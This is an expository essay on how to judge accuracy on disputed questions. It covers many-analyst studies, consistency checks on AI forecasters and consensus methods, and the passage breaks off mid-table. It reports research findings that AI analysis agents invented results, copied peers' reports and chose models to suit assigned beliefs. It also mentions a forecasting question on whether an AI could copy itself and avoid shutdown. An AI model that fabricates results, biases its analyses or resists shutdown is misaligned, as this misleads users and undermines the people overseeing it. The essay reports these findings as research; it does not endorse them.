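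In *Has the Credibility of the Social Sciences Been Credibly Destroyed?*, Auspurg and Brüderl (2021) make a similar case about the red cards. After reanalysing the data, they argue that the teams had understood the question differently, and that the results fall in a narrow range once someone defines exactly what to estimate. The teams' own views support the idea that the question was unclear. At the end of the project, most analysts agreed that darker-skinned players received more red cards, but on average they didn't endorse referee bias as the likely cause. Whether referees give more red cards to darker-skinned players is a different question from whether referees are biased, and the teams could answer only the first with these data.

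Gao and Xiao repeated the design of the finance study with 150 AI agents, programs that write and run their own analysis code, and found an even clearer case. The agents, built on Anthropic's Claude models, studied ten years of trading in a fund that tracks the US stock market. Agents that measured trading volume in dollars found a rise of about 6.1% a year, while those that counted shares found a fall of 4.6% a year. Both can be right, because when the price rises, fewer traded shares can be worth more in total.

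For some of the other hypotheses, choosing the same measure didn't bring the agents together:

| What the agents estimated | Most influential choice | Interquartile range, all agents | Among agents that chose alike |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trend in trading volume | Dollars or shares | 10.69 | 0.11 to 0.25 |
| Trend in the gap between buying and selling prices | Logarithms or plain values | 0.43 | 0.003 to 0.11 |
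| Trend in market efficiency | Absolute or signed values | 2.43 | 1.45 to 2.73 |

(The ranges are in percentage points per year.)

A system that reports a 4.6% fall in volume isn't more accurate than an expert who reports a 6.1% rise, because one figure counts dollars and the other counts shares. As with the precise versions of "main cause", the system can still be more accurate than experts on either one.

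### Do AI analysts disagree less?

AI agents make these studies cheap enough to repeat. Gao and Xiao's experiment cost $1,558, while the human study took the equivalent of 27 years' work. The agents still disagreed a great deal. On four of the six hypotheses, the interquartile range of their estimates was more than three times the typical agent's standard error.

But the agents considered fewer methods than people did. All 150 agents fitted a trend line to the data, and none calculated relative changes, which 58% of the human teams had done. Gao and Xiao suggest that the wording of the agents' instructions may have encouraged this. The spread also depended on which company's model the agents used. Of 35 agents built on OpenAI's Codex models, 34 counted shares, and the interquartile range for volume dropped from 10.7 to 1.7 points, so those agents' results alone could make the question look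 nearly settled.

After the agents reviewed one another's work, the spread of their estimates was almost unchanged, whereas Menkveld and colleagues had found that peer feedback reduced the spread among human teams. Gao and Xiao then showed each agent the five top-rated reports. Agents that ended up with the same measure gave much closer estimates than before, but they seem to have been copying. On trading volume, 87% of the agents that had used dollars switched to shares, and 68% of those that had used shares switched to dollars.

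Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, removed much of the ambiguity by telling every agent exactly which quantity to estimate. They ran nearly 5,000 analyses on three data sets, including the red-card data, and an AI auditor rejected a third of them for faults such as invented results. The analyses that passed still varied widely, and on a question about television news and political views they differed even on the direction of the effect. So different readings of the question can't explain all the disagreement. The red-card results are weaker evidence, because the published findings were probably in the models' training data. In trial runs, some agents repeated those findings without analysing the data.

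Listing the agents' choices doesn't fully explain the spread either. *ForkSCOPE* (2026), a study of how AI agents choose between analyses, reports that about a third of the 1,120 choices recovered from Bertran and colleagues' runs didn't fit the prepared categories.

### Different methods and prior beliefs

Silberzahn and colleagues asked the team leaders what they believed before seeing the data, and found that these prior beliefs correlated only weakly with the final estimates (0.14, which could easily be chance). With only 29 teams, though, the study could have missed a moderate effect. By the end of the project the correlation between beliefs and estimates had risen to 0.41, which suggests that analysts had adjusted their beliefs to their results. Statistical expertise didn't explain the spread in estimates either. The median odds ratio was 1.39 for the teams with more expertise and 1.30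 for the others, and both groups varied about equally.

Beliefs seem to have mattered more for immigration. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026) reports that, among 42 human teams, those that favoured immigration tended to find that it increases support for welfare, while those that opposed it tended to find that it reduces support. Breznau and colleagues had found that prior beliefs explained very little of the overall variation in results. Both findings can be true if the two camps' results differ on average but vary much more within each camp.

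Miao and colleagues then gave AI agents one of two opposing beliefs and told them all to analyse the data rigorously. Each agent fitted 100 models over ten rounds and chose one to report. The gap between the two groups of agents was 72% as large as the gap between the human camps. The groups had nearly identical results in the first round. Their results diverged as the agents decided what to try next, and the agents then chose final models that suited their assigned beliefs. When simple models linked immigration to lower support for welfare, an anti-immigration agent took this as a finding. A pro-immigration agent attributed the link to differences between countries and adjusted for them.

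Reviewers had trouble catching this. For 31 of 40 reports, at least two of three human experts found no major error, and those 31 included reports from both sides. Miao and colleagues also ran the agents on data they had shuffled to break any link between immigration and attitudes. The right answer was then no effect, but the two groups still leaned in opposite directions. Because the right answer is known for shuffled data, this test can show that an analyst's method produces wrong answers even when experts can't find a flaw in the report, though it doesn't reveal the right answer for the real data.

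Bertran and colleagues found a smaller effect of belief. Telling agents that the hypothesis was plausible or implausible changed their conclusions only modestly, while asking them to look for supporting evidence changed their conclusions a lot. The share of agents that supported the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher under the most encouraging instructions than under the most sceptical ones, depending on the data set. Miao and colleagues required their agents to fit 100 models before choosing one, which may have given the agents' beliefs more opportunity to influence the result.

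Experts can also disagree without anyone making a mistake or searching for a convenient result, because they started with different beliefs. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds of a claim by how many times likelier the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. If the evidence is four times likelier when the claim is true, someone who started at 50% should move to 80%, and someone who started at 1% should move to about 4%.

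When two experts disagree about the same data, a system with better priors or methods could be closer to the truth than either of them, but no one can tell from that data alone. To find out, someone has to collect new evidence that the two experts would predict differently.

### Opponents who agree on a test

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree design a test together and state in advance what each side expects. *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Cogitate Consortium, 2025) reports one such test of two theories. According to global neuronal workspace theory, we become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts it widely, and the front of the brain plays a central part. According to integrated information theory, consciousness depends on how strongly a system's parts affect one another, and the theory's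 supporters expect to find the basis of consciousness mainly towards the back of the brain.

The researchers recorded the brain activity of 256 people looking at images. Workspace theorists had predicted a burst of activity at the front of the brain when an image disappeared, and the recordings mostly didn't show it. Integrated information theorists had predicted lasting synchrony between areas at the back, which didn't appear either. Each theory also got some predictions right, and neither theory's leading supporters gave it up. Each prediction also relied on assumptions about how the theory applies to real brains and what the instruments can detect, so a theorist can drop one of those assumptions and keep the theory.

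*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes a project in which the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about the danger from AI. One group consisted of experts who were worried about AI. The other group, the sceptics, was mostly superforecasters, people with excellent records on earlier forecasting questions. Both groups estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse by 2100. Over the project, the worried group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%.

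To move from 0.12% to 20%, a sceptic would need evidence about 200 times more likely if the catastrophe is coming than if it isn't. The participants looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and might bring the groups together. One of the best was whether evaluators would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The participants expected the answer to close only about one point of the 20-point gap.

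Adversarial collaborations can help judge a system even when nobody changes their mind. If both sides accept a test as fair, a system that predicts the result better than either side has shown superhuman accuracy on that test. How much credit the system deserves on the larger dispute depends on how closely the test is connected to that dispute. In the collaboration on AI risk by 2100, the participants thought the connection was weak.

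### Experts with different standards

Sometimes experts disagree about what a good answer would be. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, had three psychiatrists rate 360 AI-written replies to invented messages about mental health. After practising with the rating scales for 90 minutes, the psychiatrists scored every reply on eight qualities, including empathy, correctness and likelihood of harm. Only about 27% of the variation in their scores came from differences between the replies, and the rest came from differences between the psychiatrists and from noise.

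The psychiatrists disagreed most about "boundaries", meaning how clearly a reply acknowledged the limits of an AI. One psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2 out of 5. Of the 170 replies that a colleague gave a 4, the first psychiatrist gave 163 a 2. Interviews showed that the stricter psychiatrist gave high marks only if the reply reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. The more lenient one was satisfied if the reply didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. Averaging a 2 and a 4 gives a 3, which matches neither standard.

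Jafari and colleagues trace the disagreements to three clinical frameworks, one prioritizing safety, one engagement with the patient, and one cultural context. But the study had only one psychiatrist per framework, so it can't separate the effects of the frameworks from those of the three psychiatrists' personalities and habits. They also report that disagreement was highest on suicide and self-harm, but in their figures it was slightly higher for replies that might reinforce hallucinations.

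Part of the dispute over boundaries is easy to settle, since anyone can check whether a reply contains a reminder. An experiment might show whether reminders make users safer. But suppose reminders make users slightly safer and also discourage some from seeking help. The psychiatrists could agree on this and still disagree about whether the reminder belongs in a good reply. A system could learn to predict each psychiatrist's scores better than any colleague could without being more accurate about which replies are good.

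## What can be proved about accuracy without knowing the answer?

Even when nobody knows the answer to a disputed question, we can sometimes prove that experts are wrong and set a minimum on how wrong they are. Proving which of them is closer to the truth is much harder. These proofs require a question with a definite answer, so they don't apply when psychiatrists disagree only about what makes a reply good.

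### Disagreement puts a minimum on error

Suppose three historians estimate that a famine killed 2, 4 and 9 million people. Their mean is 5 million, and the estimates lie 3, 1 and 4 million away from it. The variance, which is the average of those squared distances, is (9 + 1 + 16) / 3 = 8.67. Whatever the true death toll was, the historians' average squared error is at least 8.67. This follows from an exact equation:

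average squared error of the experts = squared error of their mean + variance of their estimates

The proof splits each expert's error into the difference between the estimate and the mean and the difference between the mean and the truth. Squaring their sum gives both squares plus a cross term. The cross terms add up to zero across the experts because differences from a mean sum to zero. If the true toll was 4 million, the experts' squared errors are 4, 0 and 25, which average 9.67. This equals the mean's squared error of 1 plus 8.67, the average squared difference between the estimates and their mean.

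Krogh and Vedelsby (1994), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, applied this idea to groups of neural networks and measured how much the networks disagreed on unlabelled data, which has no answer key. Scott Page, a social scientist at the University of Michigan, calls the equation the Diversity Prediction Theorem, where "diversity" means the variance.

So whenever experts disagree, the squared error of their mean is smaller than their average squared error. A system could therefore beat the average expert on a disputed question just by reporting the experts' mean, and proving this doesn't require knowing the answer. But the mean may not beat the best expert. If the true toll was 4 million, the second historian is exactly right and the mean is off by a million. The mean beats all three historians only if the truth lies between 4.5 and 7 million, and the equation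 doesn't show whether it does.

The exact equation holds only for squared error, as *Generalized Ambiguity Decomposition for Understanding Ensemble Diversity* (2013) notes. But under many other measures, the mean still has a smaller error than the individual answers have on average. According to *The Robustness of the Diversity Prediction Theorem I* (2023), a blog post, the measure essentially has to be strictly convex, which roughly means that each extra million of error adds a larger penalty than the one before. Many tests don't meet this condition. For example, if an estimate counts as right only when it is within half a million of the truth, and the true toll was 2 million, then one historian in three is right and the mean is wrong.

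The equation also works for probabilities, and *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) uses it for groups of AI forecasters. If one historian gives a claim a 90% chance and another gives it 30%, their average Brier score is 0.09 worse than the score of a 60% forecast, whether the claim is true or false.

Greater disagreement does not in itself make a group more accurate, and *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) criticises the claim that it does. In the famine example, if the estimates were 0, 4 and 11 million instead of 2, 4 and 9 million, the variance would rise from 8.67 to 20.67, and the historians' average error would rise with it. The mean would still be 5 million, exactly as accurate as before.

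Agreement is no guarantee either. Three estimates of 4.9, 5.0 and 5.1 million have almost no variance, yet the true toll could be 9 million if all three historians relied on the same incomplete burial records. Page's slides include a formula for this problem. The expected squared error of the mean of *n* experts is

*B*² + Var/*n* + Cov × (*n* − 1)/*n*

where *B* is the experts' average bias, Var is the average variance of their errors, and Cov is their average covariance, which measures how much the errors move together. Suppose *B* is 1 million, Var is 9 and Cov is 3. The expected squared error is 6 with three experts and 4.06 with a hundred. Recruiting another 97 experts removes only a third of the error, because averaging can't remove the part they share.

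The experts must also be estimating the same quantity. If some measure trading volume in dollars and others in shares, as Gao and Xiao's AI agents did, the mean of their answers estimates neither quantity, and the variance doesn't put a minimum on anyone's error.

### Incoherent probabilities

A set of probabilities is coherent if it obeys the laws of probability. One of these laws is that the probabilities of a claim and its denial add up to 1. Suppose a historian gives 0.7 to "Richard III had the princes killed" and 0.5 to its denial. The table adds up the Brier scores for the two statements, and compares them with the scores for two coherent pairs:

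| Claim, denial | Total score if the claim is true | Total score if it is false |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.7, 0.5 | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| 0.6, 0.4 | 0.32 | 0.72 |
| 0.2, 0.8 | 1.28 | 0.08 |

Lower scores are better, so the historian would have scored better with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, no matter who killed the princes. For any incoherent set of probabilities, some coherent set scores better in every possible case.

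The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved a version of this about betting. Andrews and Sarkar explain his theorem in *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) by treating each stated probability as the price of a bet. The probabilities are coherent exactly when nobody can construct a Dutch book, a set of bets that makes a profit whatever happens. At this historian's prices, a bookmaker could charge her 70p for a bet that pays £1 if the claim is true and 50p for one that pays £1 if it is false. The bookmaker collects £1.20 and pays out £1 either way.

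The philosopher James M. Joyce later based his argument for coherence on accuracy instead of betting losses. The two are closely related. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical market whose payouts follow a scoring rule, so the profit a rival can guarantee equals the smallest margin, across all possible outcomes, by which the rival's forecasts outscore the original ones.

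The guarantee applies to the total for both statements, not to each one separately. If Richard did have the princes killed, the historian's 0.7 was better than the 0.6 that replaced it, and most of her error came from giving 0.5 to the denial. An incoherent historian can also be more accurate than a coherent one. If the claim is true, her total error is 0.34, while that of a colleague who gave 0.2 to the claim and 0.8 to the denial is 1.28.

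It also has to be clear which statements exclude each other and leave no third possibility. On David Lewis's account of counterfactuals, "war would have come" and "war would not have come" can both be false, so a historian who accepts that account can coherently give them probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3.

### More evidence than the experts

The mathematician David Blackwell and the statistician I. J. Good proved results which imply that an AI system that has all the experts' evidence and more will have an *expected* accuracy at least as high as theirs, if it uses the evidence correctly.

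Suppose experts give a claim a 50% chance, and a system finds a letter they haven't seen. Letters of this kind point to the truth 80% of the time. The system then gives the claim an 80% chance if the letter supports it and a 20% chance if it doesn't. Its Brier score is 0.04 when the letter points to the truth and 0.64 when it doesn't, so its expected score is 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16, compared with 0.25 for the experts.

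The improvement of 0.09 is the variance of the system's two possible probabilities around the original 50%. A variance can't be negative, so new evidence can't make the expected score worse. It can still make the actual score worse. One time in five the letter is misleading, and reading it makes the system score much worse than the experts, who haven't read it.

But this expectation is calculated from the system's own beliefs about the claim and about how reliable such letters are. If the letters are really no better than coin tosses, the system's expected score is 0.34, and it would have done better to ignore them. In this example, reading the letter helps only if such letters are right more than 65% of the time.

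Starting beliefs matter too. An expert who gives the claim a 1% chance and agrees that the letters are 80% reliable expects to score about 0.01 by staying at 1%. She expects a system that started at 50% and read the letter to score 0.16. She therefore expects the system to be far less accurate than she is, although it has seen everything she has and the letter as well. She would expect to gain from the letter only if the system combined it with her own starting belief.

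So the theorem gives people a reason to defer to a better-informed system only if they already accept its starting beliefs and trust how it handles evidence. On many disputed questions, experts disagree about both. The system must also have all of the experts' evidence. If it has read every published book on a war but none of the unpublished papers in a historian's notes, it lacks some of her evidence, and the theorem doesn't show which of them should be more accurate.

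### How accurate can two test-takers be?

If two people give different answers to a question with one correct answer, at least one of them is wrong. Suppose they take a test of 100 yes/no questions and disagree on 30. Exactly one of them is right on each of those 30, so their average accuracy can't be higher than 85%, even if both are right on the other 70.

The rate at which a system and the experts disagree limits the difference in their accuracy, because they score the same on every question where they agree. A system that gives the same answers as the experts on 95% of questions can be at most five percentage points more accurate than they are. A system that disagrees with them on 30% could be up to 30 points more or less accurate.

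Corrada-Emmanuel (2025), in *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety*, develops this kind of reasoning for tests with any number of answer options. He considers every possible answer key and rules out the scores that no key could produce. His main example has 25 questions from MT-Bench, a test in which graders compare two chatbot replies and decide whether the first is better, the second is better, or they tie. One grader was a panel of the test's authors, and the other was OpenAI's GPT-4. The table shows how often each gave each answer, along with one possible key:

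| | First is better | Second is better | Tie |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Authors | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| GPT-4 | 4 | 18 | 3 |
| A possible key | 6 | 15 | 4 |

These totals show that the two graders can't both be right on more than two-thirds of the questions in every category. GPT-4 answered "first is better" only 4 times, so it can exceed two-thirds in that category only if the key contains at most 5 such questions. For the same reason, the key can contain at most 4 ties. The authors answered "second is better" 10 times, so the key can contain at most 14 of those. These limits allow at most 23 questions in total, but the test has 25.

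Corrada-Emmanuel reports a stricter limit of 46%, but his totals don't support it. With the answer key in the table, both graders could be right on at least two-thirds of the questions in all three categories.

The individual answers give another bound on accuracy. The authors and GPT-4 agreed on 14 of the 25 questions, and at most one of them could be right on each of the other 11, so together they could have at most 39 correct answers out of 50, or 78%. Corrada-Emmanuel also lists the majority vote of a wider group of human experts. Measured against that vote, the authors got 14 right and GPT-4 got 12, a combined 52%, well below the 78% limit.

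On 5 of the 14 questions where the authors and GPT-4 agreed, the wider group chose a different answer. The wider group may have been wrong on some of these, but agreement between the two graders could not have revealed an error they shared. Two experts who agree on everything could both have any score from 0% to 100%. Corrada-Emmanuel also points out that logic can't establish that a correct key exists. He suggests that researchers who build a key from disagreeing experts should report how accurate those experts could possibly be.

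### Consistency checks on AI systems

A single system's answers can also contradict each other. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) proposed using such contradictions to find errors in systems whose answers humans can no longer grade. If a system gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup, it should give Argentina at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage. If it gives less, at least one of the forecasts is wrong, and a tester can see this without knowing anything about football.

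AI systems are already far better than people at chess. Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess program, rates each position from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). In positions without pawns or castling, rotating or reflecting the board doesn't affect play, so the rating should stay the same. In a test of 200,000 such positions, the rating changed by more than 0.05 in 20% of cases and by more than 0.5 in about 0.1%. In another position, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning, but after the move it recommended, the estimate fell to zero.

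Giving Leela eight times as much search made these failures three to seven times rarer but didn't eliminate them. So a system can be superhuman and still make errors that a beginner can recognise. An inconsistency proves that the system is wrong somewhere, but not that people would do better.

Fluri and colleagues then tested GPT-4 on forecasts that nobody could yet score. In 11% of the question pairs, its probabilities for an event and its opposite added up to less than 80% or more than 120%. It did worse on more complex checks. Telling GPT-4 to write out the opposite question and answer both together cut the 11% to 3%, but it didn't fix the other kinds of inconsistency, and it made GPT-4 slightly less consistent when they reworded a question.

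They also found a check that works for judgements with no agreed answer. They asked GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects. For 78 of them, it refused bail at first but granted it when they made the suspect's criminal record worse. People who disagree about who should get bail can still agree that a worse record shouldn't help a suspect get it.

### Does consistency track accuracy?

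Paleka and colleagues tested whether more consistent systems are also more accurate. They asked a range of AI forecasters about events that had already happened but that the underlying models couldn't have seen in training. They ran ten consistency checks and compared the results with the forecasters' Brier scores. The correlations varied a great deal:

| Check | Forecasting-site questions | Questions from news articles |
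| --- | --- | --- |
| Do an event and its opposite add up to 100%? | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Does a reworded question get the same answer? | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Does P(A) × P(B if A) equal P(A and B)? | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| All ten checks together | 0.62 | 0.49 |

(A positive correlation means that more consistent forecasters were more accurate. These figures use the betting-profit measure of inconsistency.)

Scores on the conditional probability check tracked accuracy on both sets of questions, but on one set, forecasters that did better on the simplest check tended to be less accurate. Paleka and colleagues accept that part of the correlation arises because better models are both more consistent and more accurate. To test whether consistency itself helps, they built a forecaster that asked a model several related questions and adjusted the answers to make them consistent. It became more consistent on the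 checks used for the adjustment, but its forecasts didn't reliably become more accurate.

This is consistent with the guarantee that coherent probabilities beat incoherent ones, because the guarantee covers the whole set of related questions, and this forecaster kept only the adjusted answer to the original question. The guaranteed gain can also be small. For the historian who gave 0.7 and 0.5, it was 0.02 on a total score of 0.34 or 0.74, depending on the true answer.

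Newer studies found the same pattern with more recent models. Andrews and Sarkar asked 15 models for the chances that a stock's return on the next day would fall in various ranges. They measured incoherence by the profit that someone could guarantee by betting against the answers. The ranking by coherence was close to the ranking by accuracy, with a correlation of 0.91. But the guaranteed profit was about 100 times as large for the least coherent model as for the most coherent one, while the Brier scores, which measure accuracy, all fell between 0.197 and 0.216. Large differences in coherence went with small differences in accuracy, at least for stock returns, which are very hard to predict.

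Coherence also depended on how the questions were asked. Most of this testing used OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, which became less coherent when the user mentioned that their phone battery was at 70%. Nearly all the incoherence disappeared when the model received all 14 questions about a stock at once. A good result on a consistency check may therefore reflect how the tester asked the questions as well as what the model believes.

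*Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) used questions with known probabilities, so it could measure coherence and accuracy separately. In one example, several newspapers, some more careful than others, report on whether a textile plant will close. There is a 26% chance that one of them, the *Gazette*, is careful. The plant has an 11% chance of closing if the *Gazette* is careful and a 37% chance if it isn't. The overall chance of closing must then be 0.26 × 11% + 0.74 × 37%, or about 30%. Potash asked a model for each of these numbers in a separate conversation, then compared its direct answer for the overall chance with the one calculated from its other answers.

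The two answers differed by less than 2 percentage points on average for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. In all seven models tested, larger gaps between the answers went with larger errors, with correlations from 0.40 to 0.62. Some of this correlation is inevitable, because if two answers are far apart, at least one must be far from the truth.

The gap between the two answers doesn't show which one to trust. When they were far apart, the calculated answer was the better one 64% of the time for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, but only 28% of the time for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5. Potash could calculate these rates only because he had the true probabilities. On a disputed question, a tester could see that a model had contradicted itself but wouldn't have the true probabilities to help decide which answer to keep.

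None of these four studies ran the same checks on human experts. They suggest that inconsistent models are often less accurate, but they don't show that a model is more consistent than historians or economists, let alone more accurate.

### How a consistent system can be wrong

Consistency checks compare a system's answers with one another, so they miss any error that leaves those answers consistent. Andrews and Sarkar point out that a forecaster who is certain every stock will rise by exactly 150% tomorrow is coherent. Paleka and colleagues note that a forecaster who answers 50% to every question passes several of their checks.

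Potash found a less extreme case. GPT-6.1 Sol was the most coherent model he tested, but its answers were about four times as far from the truth as from each other. He measured both distances in log-odds, a scale that stretches differences near 0% and 100%. Many of his questions used words such as "usually" in place of numbers. A model that always treats "usually" as 90% when the real figure is 70% will be wrong every time without contradicting itself.

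Historians can make the same kind of mistake. If a historian trusts a forged confession attributed to Richard III, she may give a 95% chance that he had the princes killed, and adjust her views of his allies, his motives and the other sources to fit. Her probabilities can be coherent, and so can those of a colleague who spots the forgery and says 50%. She might never contradict herself, even if she were asked more questions about the murders, but an examination of the ink might show that someone wrote the confession a century later.

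## Can agreement among experts reveal who is accurate?

A historian who trusts a forged confession will disagree with colleagues who spotted the forgery, even if her own answers are all consistent. If the historians answer many questions, their pattern of agreement can sometimes reveal how accurate each one is, even without an answer key. But most of these methods work only if the experts make their mistakes independently, and experts on a disputed question have often learned from the same teachers and books.

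### Working out accuracy from agreement

Anthropologists wanted a way to judge accuracy from agreement because the people they interview usually know more about their own culture than the interviewer does, and often disagree. Romney, Weller and Batchelder (1986), in *Culture as Consensus*, illustrate the idea with tennis. Tennis players mostly give the same answers to questions about tennis because they know the answers, while people who don't play guess and give varied answers. So someone who agrees with the others more often probably knows more. Their mathematical model, now called cultural consensus theory, uses this pattern to estimate both how much each person knows and what the right answers are.

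Suppose three historians, Ruth, Simon and Tess, each judge whether several hundred medieval charters are genuine or forged. Nobody has an answer key, but we can count how often each pair agrees:

| Pair | Agreement (*M*) | Corrected for guessing (2*M* − 1) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ruth and Simon | 78% | 0.56 |
| Ruth and Tess | 74% | 0.48 |
| Simon and Tess | 71% | 0.42 |

In the model, a historian either knows the answer or guesses, and a guess on a yes/no question is right half the time. The probability that she knows is her competence, *D*. Two historians always agree when both know the answer, and agree half the time otherwise, so

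*M* = *D*₁*D*₂ + (1 − *D*₁*D*₂)/2

which rearranges to 2*M* − 1 = *D*₁*D*₂. The corrected rate for each pair is therefore the product of their competences. Multiplying Ruth's two corrected rates and dividing by the third gives the square of her competence, 0.56 × 0.48 / 0.42 = 0.64, so her competence is 0.8. The same calculation gives 0.7 for Simon and 0.6 for Tess. Ruth knows 80% of the answers and guesses half of the rest correctly, which makes her accuracy 90%. Simon's is 85% and Tess's is 80%.

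We can use these accuracies to weight each historian's vote. The odds that Ruth is right are 9 to 1, compared with 5.7 to 1 for Simon and 4 to 1 for Tess. If Ruth calls a charter genuine and the other two call it forged, the odds of forgery are 5.7 × 4 / 9, or about 2.5 to 1 (assuming that genuine and forged charters are equally common). An answer key inferred this way is right on 94% of the charters, more than any of the three historians. The University of Manchester's *What is Cultural Consensus Analysis?* compares the method to recovering a test's lost answer key from the test-takers' answers.

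Romney and colleagues assume that each question has one correct answer, which is the same for everyone, that people answer independently, and that all the questions are equally hard. They also assume that nobody does worse than guessing. Without this last assumption, the calculation has a second solution, because Ruth, Simon and Tess would agree at the same rates if they were right on 10%, 15% and 20% of the charters.

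Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, address a similar problem in medicine, where several observers record facts about a patient and some record them wrongly. Their model allows each observer a different error rate for each kind of mistake, since a doctor may miss many cases of a disease but rarely report one that isn't there. The calculation usually starts from a provisional answer key, such as the majority vote. It measures each observer's error rates against that key, uses the rates to reweight the votes and revise the key, and repeats these steps until the results stop changing. Researchers now use the model to combine labels from many annotators into training data for AI systems. The model assumes that observers make mistakes independently. If most of them share a mistake, the provisional key contains it from the start.

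### When experts share their mistakes

Suppose that Ruth and Simon studied under the same professor and picked up the same wrong ideas about royal seals. They are still right on 90% and 85% of the charters, but because they now tend to be wrong about the same ones, they agree on 90% instead of 78%. Tess trained elsewhere, and her agreement with each of them hasn't changed. The corrected rate for Ruth and Simon rises from 0.56 to 0.8, and the estimates go wrong:

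| Historian | Real accuracy | Estimate if mistakes are independent | Estimate if Ruth and Simon share mistakes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ruth | 90% | 90% | 98% |
| Simon | 85% | 85% | 92% |
| Tess | 80% | 80% | 75% |

Tess loses five points even though her answers haven't changed. The inferred key also gets worse. Ruth's estimated odds of being right are now about 45 to 1, more than Simon's and Tess's combined (about 34 to 1), so the key follows Ruth on every charter. It is right 90% of the time, but anyone who trusts the calculation will believe it is right 98% of the time.

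With three historians, the data can't reveal this, because three agreement rates are just enough to calculate three competences. A fourth historian would add three more rates but only one more competence, so the rates could be inconsistent with any set of competences, which would be a warning. Romney and colleagues describe a simpler warning sign. If some people agree with each other less often than chance would predict, the group has no common body of knowledge and the model doesn't apply. Two rival schools of historians who reject each other's conclusions would probably trigger this warning. It would show that the method fails on their dispute, but not which school is right.

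If *everyone* shares the mistake to a similar degree, the calculation gives no warning, because it treats the common cause behind the answers as the truth. If all the historians learned to date charters from one faulty handbook, the handbook is also a common cause, and those who follow it most closely will get the highest ratings. Hard questions have a similar effect, because a clever forgery fools several historians even if they have never met.

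This matters less in the fieldwork for which Romney and colleagues developed the theory. They cite a study in which the anthropologist James Boster led Aguaruna people in Peru through gardens and asked them to name the varieties of manioc, a root crop. People who agreed more with others also gave more consistent answers when he asked them again. What the Aguaruna call a plant depends on what Aguaruna speakers say, so their agreement helps to make an answer correct, whereas agreement among historians has no effect on whether Richard III was guilty.

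### Asking experts to predict each other

People who know the right answer to a trick question often also know which wrong answer others are likely to give. Some methods therefore ask people both for their own answer and for a prediction of how others will answer.

Dražen Prelec of MIT proposed the Bayesian truth serum in 2004 as a way to pay people for honest answers that nobody can check. It rewards people for predicting the others' answers well, with a bonus if their own answer is more common than the group predicted. The bonus encourages honesty because people's own opinions are evidence about what others think. Someone who liked a film has some reason to expect that others liked it too, so she will usually expect her real opinion to be more common than the average prediction.

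Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, turned this idea into a rule that picks the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that more people give than the group predicted. Suppose we ask whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, and 65% of people say yes. They expect 90% of others to agree with them. The 35% who say no know that the capital is Harrisburg, but they expect most people to think of Philadelphia, so they predict that 75% will say yes. The average prediction is about 85% for yes and 15% for no. "No" gets 35% of the votes, far more than predicted, so the rule correctly picks it over the majority answer.

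According to MIT News, the rule made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting in tests on state capitals, general knowledge, skin diagnoses by dermatologists and art prices at auction. The questions all had known answers, so the researchers could count errors. Prelec and colleagues also claim that the rule can handle "legal or historical disputes", but these tests provide little evidence on whether it can.

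Historians who study a famous dispute have read one another's work and know roughly how the profession is split. If 60% of them blame Richard III for the princes' deaths and everyone knows it, then everyone predicts 60% and neither answer is surprisingly popular. When an answer is surprisingly popular, the cause may be something other than hidden knowledge. For example, younger historians might have stopped blaming Richard because that view went out of fashion, and older colleagues might not have noticed.

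Paying people to report what they really believe is useful in a survey about drug side effects, but an honest expert can still be wrong. The evidence that these payments make people honest is also thin. Lehmann (2025) reviews more than 25 such methods in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* and concludes that he can't yet recommend using them. Most studies of one method, the Bayesian truth serum, told people that honest answers would earn them the most. People did become more honest, but these studies test the announcement more than the scoring. In one experiment that showed people their scores without the announcement, they gradually stopped claiming to recognise made-up names. Another experiment tested peer prediction, a related method that pays people according to how well their answers predict other people's. Players soon learned to coordinate on false reports that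 paid better, and became less truthful than people paid a flat fee.

Many of these methods also assume a common prior, meaning that people with the same evidence would hold the same beliefs. Lehmann notes that published data often show people starting from very different beliefs. Experts may dispute a question because of these different starting beliefs.

### Reciprocal scoring

Lehmann suggests that simpler methods may work better, and reciprocal scoring is one of the simplest. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) divide forecasters into two separate teams and pay each one according to how close her forecast is to the other team's median. If she expects the other team to work hard and get near the truth, her best strategy is to look for the truth herself.

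They tested this in June 2021 on 1,284 members of the public, who forecast ten quantities for the end of that month, such as Covid cases, temperatures and oil prices. The researchers promised prizes on different terms to three groups, and added 17 superforecasters for comparison. The last column shows the median error, on a scale where the first group's average is zero and lower is better:

| What earned a prize | Forecasters | Median error |
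| --- | --- | --- |
| Luck (a random draw) | 433 | −0.34 |
| Closeness to the real outcome | 423 | −0.53 |
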